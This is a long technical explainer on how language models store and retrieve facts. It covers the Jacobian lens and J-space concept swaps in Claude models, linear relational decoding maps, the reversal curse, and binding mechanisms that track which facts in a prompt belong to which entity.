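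To see what the subject's hidden state contained, researchers multiplied it by the model's output matrix, as though it had come from the last layer, and listed the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For Joe Montana, an American football player, the list included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". In the upper layers, nearly half of the listed tokens, excluding common words, also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Switching off parts of the network showed that early feed-forward layers supplied most of these attributes. Attention heads in later layers then extracted the requested attribute in about 70% of cases, and the weights of these heads often encoded links between subjects and attributes. This account gives attention a larger role in recall than Meng and colleagues had.

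### Partial answers that add up

*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) examined recall on a small dataset and found several distinct mechanisms. Each is too weak to produce the correct answer alone, but their contributions add up to it. The four-step account, by contrast, suggests a chain in which every step is necessary.

For example, suppose one mechanism responds to Jordan's name and adds 3 points to the scores of "basketball", "Chicago" and "Nike". Another responds to the word "sport" and adds 3 points to "basketball", "tennis" and "golf". Neither mechanism can pick out the answer alone, but together they give "basketball" 6 points and each of the other four words 3. When the model converts scores to probabilities, that 3-point lead makes "basketball" about 20 times as likely as any of the other four.

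Therefore, blocking one mechanism may weaken an answer without changing it, and the model can answer a question about Jordan without computing anything like a complete triple.

Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, treat this additive picture as a refinement of the earlier pathway. They trained linear probes to identify which of five relations a sentence expressed, using the outputs of individual attention heads just before the model named the second entity. The probes were right about 90% of the time, but accuracy fell to about 65% when the probes used only what the heads had brought from the first entity's last token. Much of the information about the relation evidently comes from elsewhere in the sentence, as Geva and colleagues' experiment suggests.

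### The Jacobian lens

The network encodes information somewhat differently from layer to layer. Reading a middle layer with the output matrix, as Geva and colleagues did, assumes that the encoding stays the same, and the method often returns nonsense in earlier layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a correction called the Jacobian lens and applied it to Claude models.

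A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. For layer $\ell$, the researchers computed

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

In words, they measured how a tiny change to the hidden state at position $t$ would alter the last layer's hidden states at that position and all later ones. They then averaged over positions and over a thousand samples of text (this is the $\mathbb{E}$). To read a hidden state $h_\ell$, they calculated

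$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)),$$

where $W_U$ is the model's output matrix and norm is a rescaling step. The result is a ranked list of the words that the hidden state disposes the model to say, now or later.

The averaging separates a concept from its use in any one sentence. In a question about how many legs a spider has, the hidden state may be about to produce "8". Across many other texts, though, the same pattern mostly makes the model more likely to output "spider", so the lens shows "spider". Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, adds a second reason in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a collection of reviews that Anthropic invited. The change is too small for later layers to work out new associations from it, so the lens tends to show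 what the hidden state already contains.

The lens also gives each word in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. J-space is Gurnee and colleagues' name for the part of a hidden state that a small number of these directions, typically up to 25, can reproduce. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in hidden states.

### Swapping France for China

With a direction for "France" and another for "China", an experimenter can exchange the two. If $V$ holds the two directions side by side and $c$ holds the amounts of each in the hidden state $h$, the edited state is

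$$h + V(\sigma(c) - c),$$

where $\sigma$ swaps the two amounts. Everything else in the hidden state stays the same.

The researchers made this edit at every token, across a band of middle layers, while Claude answered questions about France. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, reports four of Claude's answers: Beijing for the capital, Chinese for the language, Asia for the continent and the yuan for the currency.

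The experimenters used the same edit each time and had derived it without reference to capitals or currencies. Anthropic argues that if the model kept a separate record of the country for each kind of question, the edit should have changed at most one answer. A single direction could overlap with several records, but records that all lie along the same direction are effectively a shared representation.

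France is a favourable example, because swaps between countries succeeded most often. The full test made 192 swaps across countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category. The answer changed as intended in 76 swaps (40%), or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the edit. At normal strength, swaps between countries succeeded 42 times out of 48, and swaps between number words never did. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens before the swap. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in directions that differ from those of the number words.

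The country result doesn't show what the four questions share. The edit might replace the identity of the country, which the model then uses to look up a capital or a currency. Or it might make everything Chinese more likely, while the question makes capitals more likely, so that "Beijing" gets the largest combined boost. Questions that require an unstated intermediate step help distinguish these possibilities.

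### Questions with an unstated step

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal and then recall how many legs it has. The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this on 50 two-step factual questions, each time with a random replacement from the same category. The answer changed to match the replacement in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

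Swapping the animals, the intermediate concept, took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the numbers directly, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer. If swapping the animals worked only because the "ant" direction contains some "6", both swaps should have begun to work at the same depth.

Arithmetic provides a clearer test. For "(4+17)*2+7", the lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. Replacing 42 with 63 pushed Sonnet 4.5 towards 70 (63 + 7), while replacing 21 with 63 pushed it towards 133 (63 × 2 + 7). Since the same inserted number led towards different answers, the model must have performed the remaining steps on it.

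The researchers also checked whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the hidden state. For 90 two-step questions, they built a probe for the intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging hidden states over prompts that implied it. They then split the probe's direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part made up only 10 to 15% of the direction, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of cases, and in only 6% when they also held the concept's J-space content at its original value. So these answers hardly depended on most of the information the probe had found, except through the J-space.

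Nanda raises the additive explanation for two-step questions too. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might combine a general "Frenchness" with "is a capital city" and reach "Paris" without identifying France. He considers this unlikely for the Claude models, because swapping the intermediate concept in the middle layers worked better than swapping the answer. When his team repeated the experiment on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, swapping the answer always worked better for two-step facts. Nanda suspects that the questions this smaller model could answer were too easy and involved closely related pairs such as France and Paris. The team also failed to reproduce the arithmetic result, which he attributes to either experimental error or a weaker model. The evidence for a real intermediate step is therefore good for the Claude models but inconclusive for Qwen. Even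 in Claude, the two-step route may not be the only one, since the earlier experiment on Dallas and Austin found a shortcut alongside it.

### What survives when the J-space is removed

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens directions at every token, across a band of layers, in Sonnet 4.5. They spared the words that the model was already likely to say next, so that they would disrupt its internal reasoning and not just its choice of output. The model still wrote fluently, and its performance on some tasks barely changed:

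| Task | Source of the answer | Result after removal |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | Recall, with the options supplied | Almost unchanged |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | The passage | Almost unchanged |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | Recall, with no options supplied | Well below the intact Haiku 4.5 |
| Two-step factual questions | Recall through an unstated concept | Near zero with the heaviest removal |

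On trivia questions, recall survived well when the model only had to choose among options, but suffered when it had to produce the answer itself. Anthropic's claim that recalling simple facts does not involve the J-space is therefore too broad. Trivia questions often describe an entity indirectly, so some may contain a hidden step, which would explain part of the drop in recall.

Some simple recall survives when the J-space is removed. This also seems to conflict with the France experiment, in which changing "France" in the J-space changes the capital the model names.

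The additive account offers a likely explanation. In a direct question about France, the country's name is in the prompt. Early layers can add attributes to the hidden state at that token, and attention can carry them to the last position without going through the J-space. Removing the lens directions takes away one contribution and leaves the others in place. A swap takes away the same contribution and also adds evidence for China, which may be enough to outweigh what remains. (In the same way, removing one witness from a trial does less damage than having that witness testify for the other side.)

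No token in the spider question names the spider, so the model has to compute that concept and make it available to whatever recalls the number of legs. If it does this mainly in the J-space, removing the J-space deprives the second step of most of the information it needs. Writing the steps down gives the model another way to pass on intermediate results. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, removal hurt performance much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer immediately.

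This explanation fits the results but does not establish which questions count as simple. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a task needs the J-space when the model must pass an intermediate result to whatever operation the context requires. They found a similar division when swapping the language of a passage changed some of the model's answers but not its ability to continue the text. They acknowledge that they cannot predict whether a new task will depend on the J-space.

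### How far the lens can be trusted

The standard lens has directions only for single tokens, which seriously limits its use for studying entities because most names have several. For "Tchaikovsky", it has a direction only for a fragment such as "tch". Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a variant for about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude wrote short passages that stopped just before the word would appear, and the researchers averaged the model's hidden states at those points. They then subtracted the average for other words and adjusted for how hidden states normally vary. When they asked the model for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, using the variant to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven changed "Russian" to "German", while swapping only the first fragments of the two names did not. However, the variant sometimes shows the final answer too early and misses the intermediate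 concept.

The lens's readouts are also mostly noise in the first third of the network. Much of the work of assembling a name and adding attributes to it happens in early layers, so the lens is better suited to studying the later part of the recall pathway. Even in the middle layers, the researchers cannot make sense of some readouts.

Nanda points out that errors in the directions matter more for edits than for readouts. The earlier caution about deleting directions therefore applies here too, because a model that can still do a task after the removal might be using what was left behind. The collapse on two-step questions is harder to dismiss. General damage to the model could explain some of it, but probably not all, since other tasks were almost unaffected.

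The number of words in a readout is a poor guide to how many entities the model is handling. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache note in their commentary that the 25 or so active directions often describe several aspects of one thing. The readout also doesn't show how its words relate. For example, a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show that the spider has eight legs.

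## Are relations held as separate, reusable operations?

A knowledge graph, such as Wikidata, is a database of facts written as triples, such as (France, capital, Paris). The label "capital" is separate from any particular country, so a program can combine it with any country in the database, including newly added ones. A language model might similarly have a single "capital of" operation that works on every country, or it might have learned each capital as an isolated association.

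Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, proposed a precise version of the first possibility. For some relations, they argued, everything the model does between the subject and the answer comes close to an affine map, which multiplies by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed list of numbers:

$$o \approx W s + b.$$

$s$ is the hidden state at the subject's last token in a middle layer, and $o$ is the last layer's hidden state at the position where the model predicts the answer. Each relation has its own $W$ and $b$, which must work for every subject. The proposal is surprising because many layers of attention and non-linear feed-forward computation lie between $s$ and $o$.

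### Estimating the map

Hernandez and colleagues derived $W$ and $b$ from the model's own computation, without training a probe. Let $F(s)$ be the model's output state when it receives $s$ in a prompt that asks about the relation. Close to a known subject $s_i$, a smooth function is nearly straight, so

$$F(s) \approx F(s_i) + J_i(s - s_i) = J_i s + \big(F(s_i) - J_i s_i\big),$$

where $J_i$ is the Jacobian of $F$ at $s_i$. Averaging $J_i$ over eight example subjects gives $W$, and averaging the part in brackets gives $b$. (The Jacobian lens is a close relative that is not tied to any one relation and leaves out $b$.) Because the model rescales its hidden states along the way, this estimate makes the output change too little from one subject to the next. The researchers corrected for that by multiplying $W$ by a constant, 2.25 in the case of GPT-J.

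A two-dimensional example shows what each part does. Suppose a country's hidden state has only two numbers. The first separates France (1) from Japan (−1), and the second records population, which is irrelevant here. Let France be $(1, 0.7)$ and Japan $(-1, 1.2)$, and suppose that the estimate for "capital of", made from other countries, is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

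For France, $Ws + b = (2, 0) + (0, 3) = (2, 3)$. For Japan, it is $(-2, 3)$. The model scores each word by multiplying this result by the word's own direction and adding up:

| Word | Direction | Score for France | Score for Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 1) | 5 | 1 |
| Tokyo | (−1, 1) | 1 | 5 |
| French | (1, −1) | −1 | −5 |
| Japanese | (−1, −1) | −5 | −1 |

The matrix $W$ drops the population and keeps what identifies the country. The constant $b$ favours capital cities over languages, but by itself gives Paris and Tokyo the same score. With the same $W$ but $b = (0, -3)$, the map would return "French" for France and "Japanese" for Japan.

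Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the map's top-scoring token matches the full model's. It measures agreement with the model, whether or not the model is right. If the model wrongly gives "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, a faithful map also returns "Sydney".

A faithful map could still describe a pattern that the model doesn't use, so the researchers inverted the map to calculate edits that should change the model's answer. In the example, changing Paris to Tokyo requires moving the output by $(-4, 0)$, which means moving the country's hidden state by $(-2, 0)$. They made such edits inside the model and counted a success if the model then gave the new answer.

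### How well the maps fit

The test covered 47 relations and used only facts the model already answered correctly. In GPT-J, faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half the relations. The edits generally succeeded where the maps were faithful, with a correlation of 0.84 across relations. Maps that started from the subject's input embedding did much worse, which fits with early layers adding attributes to the subject.

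But for some relations, linear methods reproduced few of the model's answers. GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies, yet no linear method reproduced more than 6% of those answers. The relations with the worst results were mostly ones whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that these relations may have too many possible answers for the model to encode linearly in one layer.

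The maps can also recover an answer that the model does not give. The researchers stated twice in a prompt that the capital of England is Oslo and asked GPT-J to complete the sentence a third time. On nearly 12,000 such prompts, covering many relations, the model's top prediction was the true answer 2% of the time. When they applied the relation's map to the hidden state of the last mention of the subject, the true answer ranked first 54% of the time.

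For facts about the world, faithfulness depends substantially on the constant $b$. In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, Xia and Kalita (2025) removed $b$ and the scaling and tested $Ws$ alone on GPT-J. Faithfulness dropped from 95% to 90% on relations between word forms, such as singular and plural, and from 61% to 40% on the remaining relations, which included encyclopaedic facts and word meanings.

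The Jacobian estimate may also miss linear structure. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe instead. The probe predicted the model's answer to a question about a sentence from the hidden state of the sentence alone, without the question. At the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, its F1 score against the model's own answers was 0.98 for the sentence's language and 0.88 for whether the sentence expressed an opinion. The Jacobian method came close to the probe only on whether a sentence was true. The language and tense of a sentence were readable from early layers, while truth and opinion became most readable around the middle.

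If a relation were a single operation, rewording the question should make little difference. Replacing "True/False" with "Yes/No" or "Valid/Invalid" had almost no effect on the probe's accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B, but it had a larger effect in Gemma-2-2B, especially in early layers. However, these questions are a much easier case than finding a company's chief executive, because they concern whole sentences and have few possible answers.

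### Does each map belong to its relation?

A map for "capital of" might fit well and still do something less specific than finding capitals. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* by applying each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. They scored the results against the true answers rather than the model's own, so their "faithfulness" score measures accuracy.

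Most maps for Hernandez and colleagues' 47 relations worked best on their own relation, but some also worked well on others, with several scores above 0.7. Christ and colleagues then built a set of 79 relations chosen to overlap in meaning. The maps for these relations fell into groups whose members could replace one another. For example, the maps for the country of a landmark and the country of a dish both seem to extract "country of X". Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract coarse properties of the subject and do not represent specific relations.

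The evidence is uneven. Maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a personality trait were interchangeable at about 0.65, but that is not very impressive because there are so few possible answers. The country group is more convincing because there are many countries to choose from. Some overlaps are also superficial. For example, a map that returns the first letter of a word works on superlatives because "strongest" and "strong" begin with the same letter.

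A related experiment compressed all 47 maps into one shared structure. The separate maps take about 788 million numbers to store. A shared version with fewer than a million was more accurate than separate maps estimated from eight examples each. It could produce a map for a new relation only if its training set included a very similar one. But in arithmetic, where relations such as "plus 6" and "plus 7" form a regular series, it produced maps for new relations with 96% accuracy. So the relations between entities do not seem to form a similarly regular system, at least in a sample of 79.

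### Predicting the fit without the relation

In Olmo-3-7B, an open model, a linear map for a country's capital matched the model's output 87.5% of the time, while the map for a person's father matched it 7.5% of the time. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) could predict to a considerable extent how well such maps would work without knowing what the relation was, which suggests that linearity is not a property of the relation itself.

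The researchers placed each subject in a neutral prompt, such as "France is known for", and read the subject's hidden state with a variant of the Jacobian lens. They then checked how high the model's answer to the real question ranked in the resulting list of words. For the capital of France, they checked the rank of "Paris", even though the prompt didn't mention capitals. Across 28 relations, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the faithfulness of the maps. The correlation rose to 0.78 after they controlled for how common the answers are as words and how many subjects share each answer. In six other models, the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.69.

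This suggests that a map fits well when the answer is already prominent in the model's representation of the subject. France brings Paris to mind, for example, but few people are known for their father. The number of possible answers also affects the fit. Maps for the gender of a name fit better than the score predicts because there are only two main options, while maps for parents and chief executives fit worse because almost every subject has a different answer.

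The correlation is a poor guide to individual facts. Within a single relation, an answer's prominence was only weakly related to how well the map recovered it, with a median correlation of 0.24. This is partly because the model sometimes identified the wrong entity. For Rolf Thommessen, listed in the data as an actor, the top word was the beginning of "whistleblowing", apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for that. The standard scoring method also checks only the first token of an answer. When asked where people studied, the model began with "University" for 54 of 91 people, and a map that returned "University" counted as faithful.

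Rohweder and colleagues also took the maps apart to see which part carries the relation. They used 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, and 24 athletes. For each pair of relations, they kept one relation's constant $b$ but replaced its subject part, $Ws$, with the one from the other relation. The table shows how often the result was the correct answer to the question that the constant came from:

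| Relation supplying $b$ | With its own $Ws$ | With the other relation's $Ws$ | $b$ alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city (22 countries) | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Largest city (22 countries) | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Position played (24 athletes) | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| Sport played (24 athletes) | 22 | 21 | 6 |

For Australia, the subject part might make both Canberra and Sydney more likely, and the constant would select between them. Similarly, in the two-dimensional example, changing only $b$ turned "Paris" into "French".

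This weakens the hypothesis that the model has a separate operation for each relation. An affine map describes how the model answers many questions, but most of what distinguishes one relation from another seems to be a fixed shift towards a kind of answer. That shift can be reused across many subjects, but it depends on the subject's hidden state already containing the right attribute in an accessible form. However, the experiment covered only two pairs of relations. The maps for cities were right for 12 of the 22 countries, while the model was right for all of them, so the model must do something that the maps leave out.

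### Attributes stored in the subject

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, offer a theory that would explain these results. In their account, a subject's representation is a sum of its attributes, each encoded in a way that depends on the relation:

$$s \approx \sum_r A_r\, a_r(s),$$

where $a_r(s)$ is the list of numbers for the subject's attribute under relation $r$, and $A_r$ puts it in that relation's part of the representation. The feed-forward part then acts as a selector. Given "birthplace", it extracts the birthplace and ignores the occupation.

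They proved that with $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, a representation of size proportional to $R \log N$ is enough to store the facts this way, and the selector can be small too. A feed-forward part that stored the facts itself would have to grow in proportion to the number of facts.

Small transformers found this solution in training. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, a one-layer model learned every fact using 128 numbers per token. It needed at least 512 when the researchers kept the input representations from encoding attributes by fixing them at random values. In another experiment, they froze a trained model's feed-forward part, invented new facts and wrote them directly into the subjects' representations. The model answered many questions about the new facts without further training, so selection is a reusable operation in this setting.

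When the representations were too small to hold all the facts, about 80% of the wrong answers were the right subject's attribute for a different relation, for example a person's place of work instead of their birthplace.

In pretrained models, the evidence is only correlational. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a separate affine probe for each relation to predict the answer's direction in the output matrix from the subject's hidden state. They scored the probes by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 when the correct word comes first, 1/2 when it comes second, 1/3 when it comes third, and so on. At the best layer, the averages over five models were:

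| Type of subject | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|
| People | 0.69 |
| Companies | 0.58 |
| Buildings | 0.56 |
| Programming languages | 0.55 |
| Films | 0.44 |

These scores are well above guessing, given a vocabulary of around 100,000 tokens, but recovery is far from complete. The questions also differ by type, so the gap between people and films may reflect the questions more than how models represent films. Most of the structure develops inside the network. For people, the score was 0.44 at the input and peaked between half and four-fifths of the way through. On an independent set of facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata, the probes ranked the correct word first 53 to 55% of the time in three models, compared with 14 to 18% for always guessing the most common answer.

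### Recognising which relation a sentence expresses

The probes that Popovič and Färber trained on attention heads test whether a model recognises a relation, which is a different task from retrieving the relation's answer. The models first processed the whole text with both names blanked out, so the probes could also use information from words after the second name.

With five relations, the best accuracy was 91%, using only five training examples per relation. But dedicated systems exceed 97% on a harder version of the test. With 16 relations, the probes' F1 scores fell to between 67% and 72%, depending on the model.

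The results varied widely between relations. In Llama-3.1-8B, the F1 score was 99% for the constellation that a star belongs to and 40% for "part of". There are only 88 constellations, but "part of" applies to things as different as wheels, provinces and chapters. Precision was generally lower for relations with more possible objects in Wikidata, and for relations between entities that tend to be linked in several ways. It was higher when most of the signal the probe used came from a few attention heads.

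Surface wording may explain part of the difference, because probes did better on relations whose example sentences resembled one another. But only 5 to 8% of the errors seemed to come from following characteristic words. The task also assumes that one of the listed relations is present. A real extraction program must detect when two names in a sentence have no relevant relation, which Popovič and Färber did not test.

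### The reversal curse

A knowledge graph that contains (Tom Cruise, mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer) can be used to find either person from the other, but a language model may manage only one direction. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity child only 33% of the time.

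Web text mentions Tom Cruise far more often than his mother, so this comparison alone does not isolate the effect of name order. The main experiment avoided this problem by using invented people. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes how the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama-1 on two groups of facts. In one group, the name came first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'"). In the other, the description came first ("The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is called Uriah Hawthorne"). When the test reversed the order, the correct answer was no more likely than a random one.

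The failure applies to facts learned in training. When the prompt includes the statement about Daphne Barrington, a model can easily say who directed the film.

The way models learn may explain why a model that can name a film when given its director can fail to name the director when given the film. Predicting the next token in "Daphne Barrington is the director of..." trains the model to produce the film from the name. If recall works by a lookup that starts from the subject, training stores the film under "Daphne Barrington" and nothing under the film. Most well-known facts appear in both orders on the web, which makes the failure harder to notice.

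Later work largely supports this explanation. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model that learned to fill in blanks using the text on both sides. On one reversed task, giving the description for a name, GLM scored about 80% and Llama 0%. A modified fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping the words within each name in their normal order. This greatly improved performance on reversed questions.

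*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) trained models on facts generated from an artificial knowledge graph and concluded that they do learn that relations such as "parent of" and "child of" are inverses. This suggests that the reversal failures have another cause. Training on facts in both orders made accuracy nearly equal in the two directions.

*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) conjectures that the reversal curse arises because models do not form one consistent representation of a concept across different contexts and parts of the network. This is compatible with the word-order explanation. If a model represents a film differently as an answer than as a subject, then learning to give the film as an answer teaches the model little about answering questions that start from the film.

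A fact does not always remain true when its terms are swapped. For example, "Paris is a city" does not imply that a city is Paris. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the reversal test using an inverse relation. After learning that $A$ has relation $R$ to $B$, the model should be able to get from $B$ to $A$ under $R^{-1}$, if the original fact supports this.

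### How far the comparison with a knowledge graph holds

A model that can answer questions about a relation in both directions may still store each direction separately, whereas a graph can store the relation as one edge that can be read from either end. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) examined models in which training to fill in hidden words had reduced the reversal curse. On four benchmarks, the models answered reversed questions correctly only if training had made them predict the entity being asked for. Probes and distances between hidden states suggested that each model had stored the two directions as separate entries, and the paper found little evidence of a single representation that served both.

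Another difference is that a graph program can chain relations using a single table of facts. To find the mother of someone's wife, it follows one edge to the wife and then another to her mother. An affine map can't be applied twice in this way, because it takes a middle-layer hidden state of the subject and returns a last-layer state that is ready to become a word. Ravfogel and colleagues give two ways in which a transformer could answer such questions in one pass. It can have a lookup table of all the facts in every layer that performs a step, or it can store each subject's entire tree of connections in advance, though the tree grows exponentially with the number of steps. If the model writes down "the wife is Anna", it needs neither, because it can then look up Anna as a new subject.

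Finally, a graph with no entry for a subject returns nothing, but a model may still produce an answer. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked four models about invented subjects, with 200 questions for each of 15 relations. The models made up an answer, instead of declining, more often when the relation was closer to linear, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. Asked which country the fictitious Tedoso Hall is in, for example, one model answered "United States". This may happen because $b$ in the affine map still favours the right kind of answer, here a country, when $s$ contains nothing useful. The study did not test that mechanism, and some relations may just have answers that are easier to guess. When the models answered questions about real subjects, they were also more accurate on the more linear relations, so the structure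 that helps a model recall a known fact may also help it invent a plausible one.

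## How does a model track which facts in a prompt belong to which entity?

Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. What does Ann love?", a language model answers "pie". To do this, it has to keep track of which food goes with which person, a task researchers call binding. It can't recall the answer from its weights, which hold nothing about this particular Ann. Registering which people and foods the prompt mentions isn't enough either, because "Pete loves pie, Ann loves jam" mentions the same ones but has a different answer.

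### Matching marks

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models add a mark, which they call a binding ID, to the hidden states of both members of a pair. For the $k$-th person and the $k$-th food in a list, the hidden states are roughly

$$h_{\text{person}} = f_P(\text{person}) + b_P(k), \qquad h_{\text{food}} = f_F(\text{food}) + b_F(k).$$

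The $f$ terms encode who the person is and what the food is. The $b$ terms depend only on which person-food pair a word belongs to, so "Pete" and "jam" have one pair of $b$ terms, while "Ann" and "pie" have another. To answer the question about Ann, the model selects the food whose $b$ term matches hers.

Researchers tested whether LLaMA-30B, a Meta model from 2023, uses marks in its hidden states to link each country in a prompt to a person. In a typical prompt, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the model has to name the city where one of them lives. The researchers averaged the hidden states of second-listed countries over 500 prompts and subtracted the average for first-listed countries. This cancels out the countries and leaves the difference between the two marks. Adding this difference to the first country's hidden state and subtracting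 it from the second's swaps the marks but leaves the countries in place.

After the swap, the model put Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Its accuracy, measured against the original prompt, fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the marks on the people instead had the same effect. Swapping both sets brought accuracy back to at least 97%, as expected if the model relies only on which marks match. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

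The marks are partly interchangeable between tasks. In prompts with three people and three countries, the model was right 88% of the time with marks taken from the same task, 71% with marks from a task about coloured shapes, 47% with marks from a task with short biographies, and 30% with no marks. Feng and Steinhardt also found one question-answering task in which the model bound entities in another way. They found that when two marks lay close together in the space of hidden states, accuracy fell to about 50%, the level expected from guessing. This suggests that long lists could be a problem, since more marks share the same space.

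### Three ways to find the answer

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, extended the lists to 20 groups of entities and found three retrieval mechanisms at work:

- The positional mechanism works out that Ann is in the second group and retrieves the food from the second group. Position here means order in the list. Feng and Steinhardt had altered the information about where tokens stand in the text, with little effect on the answers.
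- The lexical mechanism uses the name in the question. It retrieves the food whose hidden state contains information about Ann.
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that leads directly to the answer.

The question "Who loves pie?" shows why the model needs the reflexive mechanism. The model computes its hidden state for "Ann" before it reaches "pie", so that state contains nothing about pie, and the model can't find her by searching for a person marked with "pie". Instead, it copies a pointer to Ann onto the later token "pie". When "pie" appears again in the question, the model retrieves the pointer and follows it back to Ann.

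All three normally lead to the same answer. To separate them, the researchers built pairs of prompts like this one:

| | Original prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| Group 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| Group 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| Group 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

They took the hidden state at the last token of the second prompt, just before the model retrieves the answer, and patched it into the original prompt. If that state encodes "second group", the model should now answer "jam". If it encodes "Ann's food", the answer should be "ale", and if it points to "pie", the answer should be "pie". If the patch does nothing, the answer remains "tea".

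"Pie" is also the correct answer to the second prompt, so the patched state might already have contained the answer. To check, the researchers replaced "pie" in the second prompt with "cod", which the original prompt doesn't mention. The model did not answer "cod" when they patched the same layer, but it did when they patched the next one. The earlier state therefore held a pointer rather than the answer itself, and that pointer had no target in the original prompt.

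With 20 groups, the positional mechanism dominated at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the model's answers in the middle. There, the lexical mechanism accounted for most of the rest when the answer came last in its group, and the reflexive mechanism did when it came first. Many of the other answers came from groups close to the one that the positional mechanism indicated, so the model seems to represent position only roughly in the middle of a list. Position became less precise as lists grew from 3 groups to 20. Padding the shorter lists to the same length with filler text made little difference, so the cause is mainly the number of groups. The pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

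Gur-Arieh and colleagues then combined the mechanisms in a formula for the score of the answer in group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}.$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the three mechanisms indicate. The positional term is a bell curve, which is wider for groups in the middle, and the other two terms each favour a single group. On a scale where 1 means identical probabilities, the formula's predictions for Gemma-2-2B scored 0.95. Position alone, treated as exact, scored 0.44, worse than treating all the groups as equally likely (0.50). A bell curve alone scored 0.69 to 0.84, so part of the gap between 0.44 and 0.95 comes from treating position as exact. The researchers averaged the model's output over 150 patched prompts for each combination of groups, so the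 score measures how well the formula predicts general tendencies, not individual answers.

### What makes a network learn to bind

A network could answer correctly without binding entities to their facts if its training data allowed an easier method. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on sequences of arbitrary tokens in constantly changing pairs. An equivalent sequence in words would be "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct continuation is "tall".

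To test for binding IDs, researchers used half of the entities to compute two average hidden states at the final name, one for when it referred to the first pair and one for when it referred to the second. They then swapped these averages in prompts about the other half. In networks trained on varied data, the answer switched to the other entity's attribute 100% of the time. The binding IDs therefore do not depend on particular names, although this does not show what would happen with a name absent from the training data.

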